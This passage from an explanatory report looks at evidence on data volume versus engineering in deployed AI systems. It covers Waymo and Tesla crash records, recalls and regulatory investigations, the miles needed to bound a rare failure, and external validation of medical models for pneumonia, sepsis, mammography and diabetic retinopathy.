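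The results do not show which part of Astra's training made the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. Astra may have learned more about how games work from better text, and it may have learned how to explore from RL in many environments. Some of those environments may have resembled ARC-AGI-3, in which case the games were less new to Astra than to the people who played them. Astra may also have learned in training to rely on the features in OpenAI's harness, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the harness from the effect of practice. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with and without game-like environments and test each one on both harnesses.

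## The record of automated vehicles on public roads

A driverless taxi has to deal with whatever happens on the road, while a benchmark contains only tasks that researchers chose. In the United States, the taxi's operator must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The resulting record is much better evidence of how well a whole system works than of which part of the system is responsible.

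### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
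|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's rounded figures. They allow for chance in those counts but not for errors in the benchmark. The top row's interval is wide for such a large effect because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, against an expected 58. Waymo calculates its own 95% intervals and describes the overall reductions as statistically significant.

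The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

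Waymo's own researchers did this analysis. They described the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles, and the company publishes the underlying crash list and mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record separately. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* applied IIHS's own standard for which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. Waymo's researchers found a larger reduction, but IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt.

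One objection to comparing automated vehicles with the average human driver is that the average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it too easy a standard. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers of recent-model cars. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody has good figures for how far they drive.

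The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong, at least on the streets where they operate. But most of this driving took place in conditions that Waymo had prepared for. The company chose and mapped those streets before it offered rides there, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo says it has too few miles to judge its rate of fatal crashes.

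### Failures under unusual conditions

Waymo has also had several failures in conditions it had not prepared for well enough. Three led to recalls, which require the manufacturer to write a report that NHTSA publishes.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The main fault was therefore in how it responded to the hazard. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an immediate remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy in May.

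NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June so that cars recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when they may be in one. It also made remote staff better able to help a car that enters one.

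A software update introduced the fault that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. Texas law requires drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a rule for this and another for not obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and the two had caused no known problems together. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove past it after the software classified them as obstructing it. In November, Waymo changed the priorities so that waiting for the bus comes first. No collisions resulted, but the company knew of 12 citations.

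Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did not set a high standard in this case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March. New data may be part of the remedy, since Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo and the school district had discussed collecting data on the buses' light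 patterns.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could mostly handle this. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. From about 5 pm, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

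In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. But according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

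Waymo responded by adding a new input and new procedures. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an alert. Another million miles of ordinary driving would not have shortened the queue of requests.

None of the remedies Waymo has described consisted only of more driving data. However, recall reports describe what the software does, not how the company trained it, so Waymo may well have used new examples to improve the recognition of construction zones. Operating at scale also helped expose these faults, since a small test fleet might have gone years without encountering a flooded 40 mph road.

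### How many miles it takes to bound a rare failure

A company that wants to show its cars are safe by driving them needs a surprisingly long record. Suppose that crashes of a certain kind happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of having none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, the company has to drive far enough without a crash to bring this probability down to 0.05:

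$$m=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's crash rate is below $r$ per mile takes about $3/r$ miles without a crash, or about $4.7/r$ miles if there is one crash. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so showing that its cars are safer than the benchmark takes about 14 million miles without such a crash. Showing that they are ten times safer takes about 143 million. For an event that happens once per 100 million miles, the requirement is 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo's entire driverless mileage.

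The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but the school-bus fault appeared with a new release. At four million miles a week, 143 million miles would take 36 weeks to drive, and a company that updates its software more often than that is always partly relying on the record of older versions.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Seven cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on the same day, and in the power cut one shortage of remote staff delayed many cars at once. Stalled robotaxis also blocked one another, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. When failures cluster, a given number of miles provides less information than the formula implies.

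Finally, a large test record can contain too few examples of rare conditions, just as a large training set can. If one mile in 100,000 is flooded, 14 million miles include about 143 flooded ones. Driving all of those without a failure would show only that the cars fail less than about once in 48 flooded miles.

### What Waymo adds to its data

Goldberg had only been told that Waymo combines learned models with conventional engineering. In August 2026 the company gave its own account, in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Together with the regulatory filings, it shows four parts of the system that do not come from a large volume of driving data:

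- The cars use three kinds of sensor. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed and can detect objects through heavy rain, fog or dust.
- Detailed maps tell the car about the road before it gets there, so that it can devote its computing power to whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.
- An independent validation layer checks every path that the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.
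- Remote assistants answer a car's questions when it is unsure, as in the school-bus and power-cut cases.

The validation layer is itself an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and AI keeps the maps up to date, so these parts are not all hand-written rules. Waymo has also moved towards the approach that Sutton recommends. It has replaced many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians, with fewer, larger models, so that data rather than human assumptions determine what matters. It has not adopted an end-to-end network, because engineers would find it hard to tell why such a network made a decision.

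Simulated driving is also a large part of Waymo's system. The company runs tens of billions of miles in closed-loop simulation and has built tools for it, such as the Waymo World Model. It uses a separate model, the Waymo Critic, to find bad driving both in simulation and on the road.

The account is less convincing as proof that each part is necessary. Waymo says its record makes it clear that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. The record shows that cars with cameras, lidar and radar can do well. But the account doesn't compare them with a camera-only version of Waymo's system, so it doesn't show that cameras alone would do worse.

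### Tesla and learning from a customer fleet

Tesla is the strongest commercial test of whether large datasets are enough, because its customers' cars can record far more driving than any taxi fleet. Its system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses cameras without lidar or radar. NHTSA's current inquiry into FSD covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If each drove 10,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 32 billion miles, over 100 times Waymo's driverless total. This is a rough estimate of how much driving Tesla could record in a year, and it presumably trains on far less.

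The fleet could also provide better data than ordinary recordings of human driving. When FSD drifts towards the kerb and the driver takes over, the car records both its own policy's mistake and the driver's correction. This resembles DAgger, with customers acting as the experts. Tesla also uses simulated data, and at its AI Day in 2021 it presented a simulator that creates labelled training scenes, including ones too rare to film.

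#### Supervised and unsupervised miles

FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the person at the wheel has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash rate therefore measures the car and the driver together. If a system would crash once every 20,000 miles by itself and its driver prevents 99% of those crashes, the two together crash once every two million miles. A system that would crash a tenth as often by itself, with a driver who has grown complacent and prevents only 90% of crashes, has the same crash rate. A low crash rate under supervision therefore doesn't show that the car could drive alone.

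Tesla also has a robotaxi service in Austin, which it opened in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. Miles driven with a monitor on board should be counted as supervised. A fair comparison with Waymo would use crashes per mile with nobody supervising from inside the car, on similar streets and with the same definition of a crash. Even for customers' cars, the basic numbers are hard to get. In July 2026, NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

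#### The inquiry into reduced visibility

That request is part of an investigation into what FSD does when glare, fog or airborne dust obscures the view. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026. Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

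Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

More data could help with part of this problem. A network trained on many images spoiled by glare should get better at detecting when glare has blocked its view, and could warn the driver or slow down sooner. But if glare hides the car ahead completely, training on more such images won't let the network recover what the camera did not capture, though a second sensor might. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The title hints at a safety benefit from radar, but the agency has not determined whether radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

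The investigation also found that limits in Tesla's records and labels prevented the company from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Even a company with billions of miles of recordings may struggle to find the crashes in them.

A later crash resembles Waymo's trouble with closed freeways. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a marked closure near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on, so the crash is not yet evidence about how it performs.

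### Why the two companies are not an experiment on data

Waymo's published record is stronger evidence of safe driverless operation than Tesla's, even though Tesla has a far larger fleet. If the amount of data decided everything, one might expect Tesla to have the stronger record. The comparison counts against the simplest version of the claim that a large amount of data is enough, but it does not settle whether engineering matters more than data volume.

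Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't show how much Tesla's data help its system. The companies use different sensors, maps, computers and training methods, and any of these differences could affect performance more than a difference in data. Waymo's taxis keep to selected areas, while Tesla's customers use FSD almost anywhere in the country. Waymo can also suspend its service when conditions are bad, as it did in the power cut. The amounts of data are also hard to compare, because a mile of lidar, radar and camera recordings contains different information from a mile of camera images, and neither company has published its full training set.

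Either company could learn more from an experiment on its own system. Waymo could train the same driving model on a tenth, a third and all of its recordings, keep everything else fixed, and test each version in simulation and then with safety drivers on the same routes. Tesla could add radar to some of its cars and compare them with otherwise identical cars in glare and fog.

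## Medical models tested at new hospitals and in clinics

Hospitals allow a cleaner comparison than Waymo and Tesla do, because researchers can test the same finished model on patients from many places. Some models have done much worse in these tests than their developers reported. Others have performed well, and in a large randomised trial AI support made breast screening more sensitive.

### External validation

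External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. A random split of the original records can't replace it, because both parts reflect the same scanners, mix of illnesses and habits of recording a diagnosis. These may all differ at another hospital, but a drop in performance there doesn't by itself show which difference caused it.

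Most of these studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, a model can have a high AUC and still raise far too many alarms.

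### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and used a third, in Indiana, only for testing. The three systems supplied 158,323 X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The table gives the networks' AUCs.

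| Training X-rays | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model's high pooled score of 0.931 came largely from telling the two hospital systems apart. Within each system, it was no better than a model trained there alone, to within 0.02. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. The hospital was therefore a spurious feature, like the backgrounds in the bird photographs.

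Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by varying how common pneumonia was at each hospital system while keeping the training set the same size. When pneumonia was equally common at both systems, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one system as at the other, the model did better on the internal test but no better in Indiana.

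Pooling may still have helped, since the jointly trained model had the highest score in Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the model's 95% interval, 0.745 to 0.885, included the score of the model trained on Mount Sinai data alone. Some of the drop may also reflect labelling, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports at Mount Sinai and NIH, while people assigned them in Indiana.

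### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

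In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged almost one patient in five but missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic took its training labels from billing codes and recorded onset as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Part of the drop therefore came from the stricter test rather than the change of hospital, and training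 on more records with the same labels would not have removed it.

The model's performance also varied widely elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

#### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

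| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model raises no alarm. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. The new version's results also match or exceed Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

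These results are encouraging, but they aren't strictly external validation, because all four health systems had supplied data to fine-tune the model. None of them ran the new model without fine-tuning, so the study can't separate the benefit of local data from that of the new method and other changes, such as Epic's response to criticism of the old labels. The study does show that local testing matters, because at Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

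The model also needs a blood count to score patients reliably in their first hour. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. They also counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm could prompt those orders and so be counted as correct, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came into use. The study did not measure whether patients fared better.

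### How disease frequency changes the share of correct alarms

A model can detect a disease equally well at two hospitals and still raise a much larger share of false alarms at one of them. If $p$ is the frequency of the disease, $s$ the sensitivity (the share of cases that the model catches) and $c$ the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}.$$

Take Michigan's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 83%, and apply them to 10,000 patients at three of the sepsis rates above.

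| Sepsis rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 108 | 1,669 | 6% |
| 4.1% | 246 | 1,630 | 13% |
| 6.4% | 384 | 1,591 | 19% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most patients don't have sepsis even at the highest of these rates. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate, and it avoided the 6% in the top row only because the model's specificity at that site was 96%.

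A change in disease frequency alone is label shift, and a hospital can correct the predicted risks for it without any retraining. If the disease has frequency $p$ in the training data and $p'$ at the new hospital, then

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}.$$

An X-ray that indicates a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, would indicate about a 2% chance at Indiana, where the rate is 1.0%. Adjusting for this difference is a form of recalibration. It keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly.

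### Resetting a threshold in London

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration in practice with Google's system for reading mammograms. They first ran it on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared over the next 39 months, while the first human reader had caught 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

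The researchers then ran the system at 12 screening sites in London, where it analyzed new mammograms without influencing anyone's care. Its alarm thresholds were based on mammograms taken around 2016, but the new mammograms were from late 2023 and early 2024. After about two weeks, the researchers found that the system would have recalled far too many women for further tests, so they raised the thresholds.

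| Share of women recalled | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The system's alarm rate had drifted, but it still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods when Kelly and colleagues used the same definition of cancer. Recalibration suits this situation. New equipment was probably one cause of the drift. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The new threshold only partly solved the problem. The aim was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, and service 2 missed that target by more than three points.

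Setting a threshold this way takes little local data, because the recall rate can be measured without follow-up. The first period included 3,678 women, which gives the combined recall rate a margin of error of about one percentage point. Checking that the system still finds cancers is much harder. The whole trial included 73 cancers found at screening, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

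If a new scanner changes the images so much that the model's ranking gets worse, a hospital needs a retrained model. Kelly and colleagues expect retraining to be needed after substantial changes in imaging. The most direct approach would be to add mammograms from the new scanner to the training data, much as recent rows were added for the tabular models. Pre-training on a large medical collection could also help with unfamiliar images, though findings by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest it wouldn't correct a bias in the hospital's own records.

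However, local training isn't always necessary. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares results from Norway's national breast-screening programme. Three commercial models had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928, and a model trained on the programme's own data had an AUC of 0.925. These figures come from separate studies, so the small differences mean little. The paper suggests that accuracy may have plateaued, and that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine the models with radiologists.

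### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that such a combination works comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

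Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

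That 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI is more informative about patient care than a test on stored images, because the model affected what the radiologists did and the researchers followed what happened to the women. But its results apply to a public programme in which two radiologists normally read each mammogram and at least one still did. They don't show that the model could work alone, or that it would help as much in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan. Studies without random assignment also found increases in cancer detection, of 17% and 18%, according to *European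 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. MASAI did not vary the training data, so it shows that this model was good enough for this use, but not how much the volume of data contributed.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google tested its eye-screening system under less favourable conditions in Thailand. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so a result could take up to ten weeks. The system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

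For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system in 11 clinics. Google had designed the system to reject poor images, but the clinics often produced them. The MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

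Laboratory accuracy usually excludes the images that a system rejects. If a model rejects 20% of images and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 72% of all images. Training on more images from dim clinics might let the system accept some that it now rejects, but it would not speed up the internet connection.

A larger study in Thailand had better results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients and reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The study ended in March 2020, so it can't show whether Google later solved the problems that Beede and colleagues described. A 2022 commentary on it, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, notes that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

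Google has since reported that the system has screened over 200,000 patients worldwide. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* lists "The more data, the better" as a myth. It says that volume matters but quality matters more, and recommends training images that reflect the range of patients and conditions in real clinics. This is a developer's account of its own experience, not an experimental result, but it fits what happened in Thailand with the model, which had been trained on high-quality scans.
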